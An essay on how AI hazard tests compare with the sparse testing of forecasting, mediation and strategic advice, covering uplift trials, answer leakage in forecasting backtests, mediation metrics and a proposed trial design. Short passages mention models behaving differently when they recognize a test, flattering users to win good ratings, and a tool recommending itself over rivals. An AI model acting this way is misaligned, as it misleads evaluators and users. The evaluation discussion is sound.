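| Who pays | Governments and AI developers | Metaculus offers about $175,000 a year in prizes | Open Philanthropy, under a three-year grant reported in 2024 | Google DeepMind | CSIS and Scale AI built it |
| How often they run | With many major model releases | Every four months, plus a small contest every two weeks | Continuously | One project, published in 2024 | One study in 2025, with a later update |
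| Access to unreleased models | Yes, under voluntary agreements | No standing access; developers can enter their own systems | No standing access; developers can enter their own systems | Google DeepMind used its own model | No; all eight models were public |
| Expert baseline | Common, but often from small samples | Ten professionals, measured each season | Superforecasters, measured in 2024; new round planned for fall 2026 | Ordinary participants acting as mediators | None |
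| Secrecy of test items | High; some tests are classified | Little need, since nobody knows the outcomes | Little need, since nobody knows the outcomes | Little need, since each group supplies new opinions | Useful, since the scenarios are fixed |
| Whether anyone must act on the result | Yes, where a developer's safety framework requires it | No | No | No | No |

The forecasting programs run at least as regularly as hazard tests and need much less secrecy. They lack early access to models, but this matters less than it would for hazard testing. A system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard only 50 days after submission. With bioweapons, the damage might be done by then, but a ministry can wait 50 days before relying on a new forecaster.

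The difference in the last row is more serious. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release partly because of the results of its hacking tests. If a model finishes last in the Metaculus Cup, its developer doesn't have to change anything and ministries don't have to stop using it.

### What each skill is missing

Tests of AI forecasting mainly lack official standing. Private groups already measure how well AI answers ordinary forecasting questions, so a government test of this would add little. Conditional and causal questions still need better measurement, but the Forecasting Research Institute has started on that. Unlike the private groups, ministries could supply questions they actually face, including some they can't publish, and say in advance what they would do with a good or bad result. A public body would also be a more neutral judge than companies that sell AI or human forecasts.

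An official body could adopt the results of an existing contest, pay for extra questions and check the scoring. This would probably not cost much. Metaculus's yearly prizes come to less than 2% of the American center's $10 million budget, although that excludes staff and the professionals' time.

Mediation has no test, official or unofficial, that can be rerun on each new model. The Google DeepMind experiment was strong, but it tested one system, built on a 2022 model, on one kind of agreement. It can't be used to compare the models of late 2026, or to find out whether they can settle a dispute in which the parties have money at stake and something to hide. Neither can the OECD's broad rating for social interaction. Official standing would be of little use until someone builds a repeatable test.

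Strategic judgment also lacks measurement, even though an expert-written benchmark exists. If a government made the CSIS benchmark official, it would be endorsing a ranking of how readily models escalate, which ministers could easily mistake for a ranking of how well models advise. The benchmark can already help a ministry check its own AI adviser for national bias, but the ministry would need a different test to measure the quality of the advice.

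## Whether uneven testing misleads people about which capabilities lead

Someone who follows both the hazard tests and the private tests of coordination skills could still misjudge which skills are further along. Testers check some skills every month with great care, and others once every year or two with a simple prompt. A rarely tested skill can seem to arrive much later than it did, so people who rely on the test results may think dangerous abilities are further ahead of useful ones than they are.

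### A lead that exists only in the record

Suppose AI models reach the expert baseline in both hacking and mediation in month 12. Testers check hacking every month with full elicitation, so they record a pass in month 12. They check mediation only in months 12 and 24, with a weak setup that makes models look four months less advanced than they are, so the models fail in month 12. The models could pass from month 16, but nobody tests them again until month 24. The record then shows them reaching the baseline in hacking 12 months before mediation, although they reached both in month 12.

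| How testers check mediation | First recorded pass | Apparent lead for hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly, full elicitation | Month 12 | None |
| Months 12 and 24, full elicitation | Month 12 | None |
| Monthly, weak setup | Month 16 | 4 months |
| Months 12 and 24, weak setup | Month 24 | 12 months |

Infrequent testing alone doesn't distort the result here, but only because one of the two tests happens to fall in month 12. If models were equally likely to reach the baseline at any time of year, yearly tests would record it six months late on average, and the weak setup would add another four months. Monthly tests with full elicitation would record it about half a month late, so the false lead would average nine and a half months.

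Testing doesn't have to be very bad to make a model look four months older than it is. The British institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a setup that cut this length by about 45% would be enough.

A careful reader could avoid the mistake by looking at both results. If models failed the test in month 12 and passed in month 24, they first passed it somewhere in between, and the skill itself may have come even earlier if the test setup was weak. Readers can't work this out from a chart that shows only a dot at month 24.

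The example fits forecasting poorly, because private contests test that skill all year. It fits mediation better, since anyone who judges AI mediation by the Google DeepMind experiment is relying on a model from 2022. There is no test to rerun on today's models, so nobody knows how outdated that judgment is.

Which capability appears to lead also depends on the test people choose. *LAB-Bench*, an older set of biology questions, includes problems about molecular cloning, which involves copying and joining pieces of DNA. According to *LABBench2* (2026), which introduces its successor, models' scores on these problems have risen above human level, though the human scores come with caveats. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) asks models to work out what DNA a scientific goal requires and to plan how to make it from the available materials. The best model scored 30.6%. People might also do badly on this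 harder test, so the low score doesn't show that models are worse than people at it. But readers would probably conclude either that AI had mastered cloning or that it had a long way to go, depending on which test they knew about.

### Errors in the other direction

The record can also make coordination skills look too advanced, because some hazard results stay secret, including those from the classified American hacking tests. If an agency in the example kept the month-12 hacking result secret until month 30, the public would learn of AI's mediation skill six months before its hacking skill.

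Easy tests can have the same effect. In the experiment behind *AI-augmented predictions*, 991 people answered six forecasting questions with access to an AI assistant. The control group used a less advanced model that gave no numerical forecasts. Compared with that group, people using leading models were 24% to 28% more accurate. The study found a clear benefit from better AI help with a coordination skill, but it used very few questions. Leaving out one unusual question raised the improvement to 41% for an assistant set up to forecast like a superforecaster and 29% for a deliberately "noisy" one.

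The forecasters in this study answered six questions on a computer, while the people in the largest laboratory trial of AI help in biology worked with living cells for eight weeks. AI may be much better at helping forecasters than would-be virologists, as comparing the two results suggests, but the difference in tasks could also explain the gap.

### Strong scores and a weak result in the laboratory

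Models looked alarmingly good at virology by early 2025. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026). But nobody knew how much a novice could do in a laboratory with a model's help.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly gave 77 participants access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. From June to August 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests.

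In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial was a much better test of the feared outcome than a question set, and it gives good reason to doubt that high scores on virology questions translate directly into dangerous help. But it doesn't show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When the researchers combined results across tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible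 interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit a modest benefit about as well as no benefit, but not a fivefold one.

The trial also tested only models from mid-2025. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with a team from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organization RAND to reread the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes, so a new trial might well find a larger effect.

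Developers released four leading models during the trial, and its results came out six months after it ended. Careful testing can therefore delay evidence about a capability, as neglect does. If newer models substantially help novices in the laboratory, a reader who relies on the 2025 trial will think this danger is further away than it is, just as a reader of the imaginary record thinks mediation arrived in month 24.

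Results can also differ a lot within the same hazard. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares this result with the laboratory trial and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Researchers seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

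"AI biology" is too broad a category to rank against "AI mediation". Anyone comparing them has to specify whether "biology" means answering questions, analyzing data or keeping cells alive.

Hong and colleagues also had an advisory board that assessed the ethical risks of publication before authorizing it. Forecasting contests rarely need such a review. Boards have an obvious incentive to hold back alarming results more often than reassuring ones, though there is no evidence that this board would have done so. If boards do this, published trials will make hazards look less advanced than they are.

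### What a model can do once and what it does every time

Even two tests of the same skill on the same day can give very different impressions, because a model that can do something doesn't always do it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this inconsistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

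They then estimated how often a model would get a question right on all four of four tries. If it answered c of the six attempts correctly, the estimate is:

chance that all four are right = C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

Here C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the c correct answers. A model that gets five of six right has an ordinary accuracy of 83%. Any four of its six answers will include at least one correct answer, because only one is wrong, but the chance that all four are correct is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. Multiplying the results for the four variants gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct.

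The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and they got at least one answer right in every group of variants. On the strict measure, which required every answer in a group to be right, they averaged only 85.8%. Small differences between models also grew on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the strict measure.

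These figures overstate how often models fail at ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly. The researchers also didn't measure how consistently people answer the same questions, so the results don't show that models are less reliable than people. Misreading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but that problem matters little to a mediator working from written statements. Another 8% or so may matter more, because in those answers the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that had changed. A model that makes this mistake might give two towns a standard water-sharing agreement and overlook an unusual clause in their old treaty.

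A model's best performance matters more for hazards than for coordination skills, because an attacker can often try again, while a mediator may not get a second chance after revealing a secret. If a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a network on each independent attempt, it will succeed at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time. If a model has a 98% chance of keeping the secret in each confidential meeting, and its failures are independent, it will get through 16 meetings without a leak only 72% of the time.

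Testers reasonably look for a model's best performance at hacking and its worst at mediation. Comparing those scores would make hacking look more advanced even if the model were equally good at both. Using the best of many tries for both skills would make the comparison fairer, but a foreign minister might then think the model's advice was more dependable than it is.

### Whether test results change what people believe

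These errors matter only if people's beliefs depend on the tests. The most direct evidence on whether they do comes from forecasts of the laboratory trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before anyone knew the results. The median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to complete the three core tasks, about five times the actual share. The virologists were the furthest off, with a median of 40%.

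Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the chance that people would cause a major outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They defined "major" as at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, they told the respondents the results of the trial and asked again. Of the 65 people who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

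A single test result can therefore probably change informed people's beliefs, though not by much. The trial surprised most respondents, yet more than half did not lower their estimates. The trial alone may not explain even this modest change, because respondents also saw one another's forecasts, and the survey had no comparison group that didn't see the results. The respondents were also experts and skilled forecasters who had agreed to think hard about the subject, whereas a busy minister might never hear of the trial.

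People may also overestimate how much a test result will change their views. In July 2025, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reported a survey of 46 biology and biosecurity experts. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3%. They said it would rise to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. By then o3 had outscored most individual virologists on such questions, which is close to that condition but not the same. Parry and colleagues still got a median of 0.3% from their respondents before the trial results came out. The two surveys asked different people slightly different questions, so this is only a hint that high scores raise people's risk estimates less than they predict.

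Neither survey included a question about which AI skills are more advanced. Someone could lower their estimate of biological risk after the trial and still think, rightly or wrongly, that AI is much better at virology than at mediation.

### What rankings do to governments

Political scientists have long studied how measurement affects governments, mostly through rankings of countries. In *The Power of Global Performance Indicators*, Kelley and Simmons (2019) argue that such rankings influence governments mainly because repeating the same comparison makes leaders worry about their own and their country's reputation. They think public ratings are especially good at getting senior officials' attention.

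Georgia's government, for example, made rising in the World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking a national priority, and the country went from 137th place in 2004 to 18th in 2008. The government also spent millions of dollars advertising this success to foreign investors. *When Do Global Performance Assessments Influence Policy Behavior?* (Parks and Masaki, 2017) describes Georgia's case and reports on a survey of 1,788 officials in low- and middle-income countries. The officials reported more influence from assessments that explicitly compared countries and let the assessed governments take part. This finding relies on self-reports, and people don't always know what influenced them.

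Rankings may also draw effort away from whatever they leave out. Bisbee, Hollyer and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Millennium Development Goals and Education* that a precise measure of one public good can lead a government with limited money to provide less of other, related goods. If AI developers behave the same way, good measures of cyber safety could lead them to move staff away from mediation, even if they knew exactly how good their models were at both. Uneven testing would then do harm without misleading anyone about which skill leads.

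The comparison with AI has a weakness, because the World Bank ranked governments, while hazard tests mostly rate companies' products. Georgia's leaders cared about their ranking because investors were watching, so AI developers are in a much more similar position to them than ministers are. The research is therefore better evidence about what developers work on than about what ministers believe.

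The American center's assessments of Chinese models are an exception, because they invite comparison between countries and the center repeats them as new models appear. If Kelley and Simmons are right, American officials may come to see the AI race mainly in terms of the skills these assessments cover. That is a reasonable guess, but confirming it would take evidence from the officials.

### The doubt that officials notice benchmarks

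Some people who work on AI risk think the worry about uneven testing is misplaced because benchmarks have little effect on people in power. In their view, politicians notice what they can see, such as a chatbot that writes good software or an accident that makes the news, but don't act when a new test shows a danger and specialists raise the alarm. If this view is right, adding mediation tests would not change officials' beliefs much either.

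Experience with forecasts gives this view some support. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts. One reason is that forecasts seldom show how a decision would change the outcome. A minister who hears that a crisis has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether sending a negotiator would lower that chance. Test scores often have the same problem, since no one can work out what to do from a score of 61% on biology questions.

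Another obstacle, according to the METR post, is that policymakers want a clear "yes" or "no", which careful studies rarely provide. Models now outscore experts on question sets, so those tests can no longer give a "no", and trials come with many caveats. The simplest result may be the least informative, which could mislead an official who remembers only that one.

But officials do use some tests, such as the classified hacking tests that help decide which models the American government asks to see early. Tests can therefore influence decisions once a rule gives them a role. That doesn't explain why officials first worried about hacking. They may have been responding to test scores, warnings from AI companies or ordinary cyberattacks.

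The skeptics could therefore be right about public benchmarks but wrong about official tests. In that case, uneven testing could still mislead people, because officials would hear about hazards through formal channels and about coordination skills only by chance. Another public leaderboard for coordination skills would then probably do little to correct this.

Slow reporting could make matters worse for officials who do pay attention. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning the best models score too high for the test to separate them. Someone who reads one assessment a year might see a skill go from poor to excellent with almost nothing in between.

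### An experiment with officials

The arithmetic in the worked example is certain, and Parry and colleagues have some evidence that a prominent result can change experts' estimates. The steps connecting them are inferred. In particular, none of these studies asked officials which AI skills lead and compared their answers with a fair measurement.

A study could do this in two stages. Testers would first take a series of models released over two years and test all of them on hacking and forecasting, with equal elicitation and comparable expert baselines. This would give the best available estimate of when each skill reached expert level. Researchers would then recruit 800 officials, legislative aides and journalists, and randomly divide them into four groups of 200. Before answering any questions, each group would see something different:

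- no information about test results
- the existing public record
- the existing record, with the date of each test and a plain account of how hard the testers tried to get good results
- the results of the new, equal tests

Everyone would say which skill reached expert level first and by how many months, then divide an imaginary £10 million between protection against hazards and tools for coordination. If estimates of the lead had a standard deviation of 12 months, groups of this size would give about a 90% chance of detecting a four-month difference between any two groups.

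Suppose people who saw the existing record put hacking ten months ahead, while people who saw the equal tests put it two months ahead. Readers of the record would then be overestimating hacking's lead by about eight months. If adding dates and test conditions removed most of that error, better labels would fix the problem for less money than a new testing program. If the budgets barely changed, the error might not matter much for policy.

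People in an experiment read what researchers give them, but officials may not do the same at work, so the group that sees nothing is useful. If its members already believed roughly what the existing record implies, the record might have reached them through briefings or the press, although news about cyberattacks could produce the same beliefs. If their answers were unrelated to the record, the skeptics would have a much stronger case.

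The first stage might be harder than the second, because developers retire old models. Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and moved its users to a newer version before Kelly and colleagues could include the older one in their main evaluation. Testers could avoid this problem by using models whose weights anyone can download, but those are usually some months behind the best. Testers would also have to give old and new models the same news for each forecasting question, so that a newer model didn't score higher just by knowing about more recent events. They couldn't include mediation until researchers had a repeatable test for it.

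## Whether coordination skills can be tested to an official standard

An official score has to be sound enough that people accept it even when they dislike the result. Testers can meet this standard for ordinary forecasts, because they can eventually check them against what happened. For mediation they have only partial measures, and even after a crisis is over, experts often disagree about what good strategic advice would have been.

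### Forecasts and leaked answers

Anyone can check a Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. If a model gives a ceasefire a 20% chance and the ceasefire happens, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Choosing the questions raises harder problems.

The safest way to test forecasting is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. But the answers can take months or years to arrive, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Researchers therefore often run backtests, asking about past events and trying to limit the model to information from before them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers leak to the model.

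An old forecasting question can reveal its answer by being included in a test. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a tester put the same question to a model in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the tester could only know the answer if she had already died. A model that knows the date of the test can work this out without forecasting skill. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had this flaw. Testers can avoid it by using only questions for which they could have confirmed either a yes or a no by the date of the test.

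Search tools also leak answers. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Later events had probably influenced how the search engine ranked old pages. Testers could instead give models a fixed archive of dated pages and a simple search tool that uses no data from later events, though this tool would probably find less.

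Testers also can't fully rely on a developer's stated cutoff date for a model's knowledge. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for one version of GPT-4o, but Paleka and colleagues got it to give the date of a November 2023 meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. The model may have inferred the date from earlier news. Using only events from after the model's release is safer, but there are very few of these when a model is new.

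Some researchers get more questions by having AI write them from old news reports. These questions can be so specific that nobody would have thought to ask them beforehand, such as whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. In one dataset, even weak statistical classifiers got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right by exploiting patterns like these.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* suggests training models only on text from before a strict date. Evaluators could test a model whose training data ended in 2010 on more than fifteen years of questions at once. This would show whether a forecasting method works, but not how well this year's model forecasts.

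### Gamblers and rare events

Even without leaks, a leaderboard can reward gambling. Suppose 40 questions all depend on who wins an election between two candidates, each with a 50% chance. An honest model answers 50% to every question and scores 0.25. A model that bets everything on one candidate scores 0 if that candidate wins and 1 otherwise. It averages 0.5, twice as bad as the honest model, but comes first half the time. A developer who enters two models, one betting on each candidate, is certain to have one come first. An official tester could reduce this problem by covering many unrelated subjects and counting a cluster of related questions as one.

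Forecasts of rare events are harder to test, although these are often the events governments most want to know about. Suppose one model gives each of 100 countries a 1% chance of a coup this year, and another gives each 2%. If 1% is right and coups are independent, there is about a 74% chance of at most one coup. A year with exactly one coup is only 1.4 times as likely if the true chance is 1% as if it is 2%, so testers would learn very little about which model to believe, even though one predicts twice as many coups as the other.

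The Brier score also penalizes mistakes about rare events only lightly. If the true chance of a coup is 1% and a model estimates it at 5%, the mistake adds 0.0016 to its score on average. An estimate of 54% when the true chance is 50% adds the same amount, although the coup forecast overstated the risk fivefold. A logarithmic score, such as the one Metaculus uses, penalizes the coup mistake nearly eight times as heavily as the other one, but a test would still have few coups to score forecasts against.

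A government could therefore set a sound standard for ordinary forecasts now, if it tested models on unresolved questions and waited for the outcomes, but it could not honestly certify a model's estimate of the chance of nuclear war.

### What a signed agreement leaves out

The most obvious measure of mediation is the share of disputes that end in a signed agreement. A mediator can raise this share by pressing the weaker side to give in, or by writing terms so vague that they settle nothing. The two towns that share a reservoir might both sign a promise to "use water responsibly" and be back in dispute by July. In some disputes, no deal is possible. If one town needs at least 60% of the water and the other at least 50%, a good mediator should find this out quickly and tell them.

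Testers can also ask the parties how satisfied they are. The parties can say whether a mediator treated them politely, but they don't know if they could have had a better deal. A town that would have accepted 40% of the water may be delighted with 45%, even if the other town would have let it have 55%. Models that flatter users could also get high ratings for poor deals.

Whether a deal lasts is a better measure, but it takes longer to observe and depends partly on luck. A bad water agreement can survive for years if it rains a lot. It is also easy to calculate the wrong percentage. Suppose two mediators each handle 100 disputes:

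| | Mediator A | Mediator B |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes settled | 50 | 65 |
| Settlements that last a year | 45 | 54 |
| Lasting settlements as a share of all settlements | 90% | 83% |
| Lasting settlements as a share of all disputes | 45% | 54% |

Mediator A's settlements last more often than B's, perhaps because A settles only the easy disputes. But B produces nine more lasting settlements, so it is fairer to compare the mediators by the share of all their disputes that end in one.

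An official test should report agreement, satisfaction and durability together, because a trick that raises one often lowers another. Vague terms get more people to sign, but more of the deals are later broken. Pressure also gets people to sign, but those who feel bullied will probably say so in the satisfaction survey.

### Simulated parties

Testers could run thousands of disputes cheaply by having AI models play the parties. Because the testers would set each party's secret limits, they would know whether a deal was possible and how much each side could have gained, which they cannot know in a real dispute.

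But simulated parties may not behave like people. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* gives several reasons to distrust simple simulations of cooperation between AI agents, and most of them apply here:

- Small changes in how testers describe a situation can change a model's behavior, even when the incentives stay the same.
- Models have probably read about the classic games in training, so they may repeat a familiar answer.
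- A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.
- A model that is bad at pursuing its own side's goals can look cooperative when it is only incompetent.

The last objection has weakened, because models that can complete a 32-step network attack can clearly pursue a goal. But more capable models may also be better at recognizing when they are being tested.

Simulated parties also have no real stake in the outcome, such as water bills to pay or voters to answer to. A model playing a mayor might accept a fair compromise that a real mayor would reject after ten years of insults from the neighboring town. If so, a mediator would look better in simulation than in real life. Human volunteers are more realistic, and testers can pay them according to the deal they get, but they still don't have to live under it.

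The Cooperative AI Foundation prefers to test specific properties one at a time, such as whether a model protects private information, keeps its commitments, or looks for changes that help one party without hurting another. It would still use simulations to check whether agents with certain properties behave as predicted. Testing one property at a time would work well for confidentiality. Testers could give an AI mediator a secret from one side and check whether the other side learned it, then repeat this with many secrets and many ways of asking. An official tester could defend the score without having to decide what a fair deal is.

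### Strategic advice without an answer key

Strategic judgment is the hardest of the three skills to score. Testers have three main ways to try, and each fails differently.

Testers can ask experts to rate the advice. This works for new situations, but the result depends on whom they ask. If raters prefer advice that fits their own leanings, a panel of six hawks and four doves will favor firmness. Replacing two of the hawks with doves reverses the ranking, even though the advice is the same. Raters may also reward confident prose. Forethought has a similar worry about AI research on conceptual questions, where training a model on what people find helpful could make it more persuasive without making it more accurate.

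Testers can use historical cases. For example, they might describe the Cuban missile crisis as it looked in October 1962 and ask what President Kennedy should do. Every leading model has been trained on accounts of how that crisis ended, so this is an especially bad case of answers leaking into a test. Changing the names may not hide the case, and changing enough details to hide it could also change the right answer. History also shows only what happened after the decision Kennedy made. A decision that had a 30% chance of starting a war may have been terrible even if no war followed.

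Testers can run war games, in which opponents respond to each move. This can expose advice that ignores the other side's next step, which a written rating might miss. But the designers set assumptions such as how likely a blockade is to provoke an attack, so a model can do well by giving advice that fits those assumptions. Players also don't risk their lives or their offices. The results are also noisy. If better advice raised the chance of winning from 50% to 60%, testers would need about 390 games with each adviser for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible when computers play every side, but not when each game occupies a dozen officials for two days.

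A modest official test is still possible, because some failures are clear. Testers can hint at the answer they want, or swap the names of two countries while keeping the facts the same, and check whether the model's advice changes. They can also count factual errors, and ask the model to predict how an opponent will respond to a real decision, then score the prediction later. A ministry could use such a test to reject unreliable advisers, but not to determine which of the remaining models gives the wisest advice.

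### What carries over from hazard tests

Hazard testers also can't measure what they most care about, because they aren't allowed to test a real attack. Some of their methods transfer to coordination skills better than others.

Testers could easily keep a set of disputes sealed, as NIST already does with its data in the AI Technology Evaluation. They could also change the amounts of money and the parties' secret limits each time, so that a model couldn't memorize the right settlement.

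Testers can also use expert baselines for mediation if professional mediators handle comparable disputes. An AI's 60% settlement rate would be impressive if professionals settled 45% of such disputes, but poor if they settled 80%. Baselines don't help much with strategic advice until someone can score the experts' advice too.

Uplift studies transfer best to coordination skills, because they measure what happens to people. The American center's guidance on them, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), came out on November 24 as SP 2400-801. It is an initial draft, open for comment until February 22, 2027, so it isn't yet a settled standard that a mediation study could claim to meet. Its title doesn't limit uplift to weapons or hacking. Whether the final version suits mediation will depend partly on whether people who run mediation studies comment on the draft.

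NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* gives guidance on automated tests of language models and agents, which could help with simulated disputes. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that in August NIST also proposed a draft four-stage method for organizations that want to build their own AI tests. The method can be adapted to many uses of AI, so a foreign ministry could apply it to mediation.

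Researchers have published more specific advice on uplift studies. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run such studies or were running them. They found nine recurring problems, and most of them would affect a mediation study too:

| Problem | Remedies from the interviews | Use in a mediation study |
|---|---|---|
| People in the control group secretly use AI | Monitor use; let participants confess afterwards without penalty | Ask both sides after each case whether they consulted a chatbot |
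| The developer changes the model during the study | Get a guarantee of a fixed version | Have the developer keep one version running until the last case ends |
| Participants know whether they have AI help | Hide this from the people who judge the results | Have someone who doesn't know who mediated check whether each deal lasted |
| Some participants use AI much better than others | Train them, or balance the groups by experience | Give every party the same short introduction |
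| Nobody agrees on what to compare AI with | Define the comparison before starting | Compare with the service's usual human mediators |

Some of these problems have already damaged studies. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing more requests while the team was preparing an experiment, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. McCaslin and colleagues warn that control participants can use commercial AI tools after hours, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't get an unapproved drug on their own.

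A mediation study would have a large advantage over hazard studies because it could recruit people with real disputes. Hazard testers can't recruit real terrorists, so they study students or other stand-ins. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* predicts that college students will take part in most real uplift studies. People with real disputes go to mediators every day, and many might agree to take part in a study.

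### A minimal mediation trial

A city's mediation service could run the trial on disputes over rental deposits. These disputes are common, involve real money and usually end quickly, and a bad settlement wouldn't ruin anyone. The trial could work like this:

1. The service asks the tenant and landlord whether they would accept either a human or an AI mediator. Both must agree.
2. A computer randomly assigns the dispute to one or the other. If a landlord has several disputes, only one enters the trial, so that the landlord can't carry tactics from one group to the other.
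3. The mediator has two weeks. A human supervisor can stop a session in either group if someone makes threats or proposes something illegal.
4. The service counts a dispute as settled if both parties sign specific terms and don't withdraw within seven days. A dispute counts as unsettled if either party walks out.
5. Six months later, someone who doesn't know who mediated checks whether both parties kept to the deal. The service also reports satisfaction and any leaked secrets.

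The testers should publish their plan, including the main outcome they will measure, before the first case, so that they can't later choose whichever measure makes the AI look best or worst.

Suppose the human mediators settle 50% of disputes and the testers want to detect a rise to 65%. They choose a 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. They also choose 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The standard formula for the number of disputes in each group is:

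n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.50 and p₂ is 0.65. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The calculation gives:

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 166

A slightly more cautious version of the formula gives 170, so the trial needs about 340 disputes. That is larger than most uplift studies; those that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts had a median of 110 participants. With 110 disputes, the trial would have little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting the same rise.

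The required number grows quickly if the testers ask for more:

| What the testers want to detect | Significance level | Disputes per group |
|---|---|---|
| Settlements rise from 50% to 65% | 5% | 170 |
| Settlements rise from 50% to 65% | 0.5% | 288 |
| Lasting settlements rise from 45% to 54% | 5% | 484 |
| Settlements rise from 50% to 55% | 5% | 1,565 |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts standards from medicine, economics and other fields into 33 guidelines, recommends the stricter 0.5% level for novel causal claims. An official body that expects criticism might reasonably add the extra 236 disputes. Skipping the measure of lasting settlements would be harder to justify, but the trial with 170 disputes in each group would have only about a 38% chance of detecting the rise from 45% to 54%. The testers should say so in advance,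 so that nobody takes a weak result as proof that AI settlements don't last.

The trial is also poorly suited to showing that AI is as good as a human mediator. If both groups settled half their disputes, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in settlement rates would run from about 11 percentage points worse for the AI to 11 points better. A city that wanted a cheaper mediator of equal quality would probably find that range too wide.

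Results on rental deposits would be weak evidence about border disputes between states. They would also apply to only one model, which its developer might replace before the six-month check. Testers can rerun a question set on each new model in an afternoon, but they would have to find another 340 disputes for each new trial.

Combining a real trial with simulations might solve part of this problem. The testers could simulate each dispute in the trial, using what the parties told them in confidence, and run the same AI mediator on it. If the simulated disputes tended to settle when the real ones did, testers could use simulations to check new models and repeat the full trial only every few years. If not, they would know to stop relying on simulations. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* expresses a similar hope for biology, that large studies of real people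 can be used to develop benchmarks that scale.

### Whether skill or trust is the limit

Some people doubt that measuring skill will matter much, because people may not use even an excellent AI mediator. Forethought expects trust and adoption to become larger obstacles for tools that help people work out what is true. As AI does more of the research and programming, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly, but it will still be hard to get people to trust the right ones.

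The mediation service's benefit from AI depends on how many people accept it. Suppose AI mediation raises settlements by 15 percentage points among people who accept it, and everyone else gets a human mediator. If 40% of disputes go to the AI, settlements across the whole service rise by only 6 points. Doubling the AI's advantage to 30 points would bring the rise to 12 points, but so would persuading people to use the existing AI in 80% of disputes. Low acceptance would also make it harder to recruit for the trial. If both sides agreed to take part in only 40% of disputes, the service would have to invite 850 pairs to enroll 340.

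People have little good reason to trust an AI mediator without a public record. Forethought expects an "impressive, legible track record" to help forecasting tools win users. It also worries that a mediocre early product could become popular, recommend itself over its rivals and be very hard to displace. If that is right, testers should publish results before people settle on a favorite, even if few officials read them at first.

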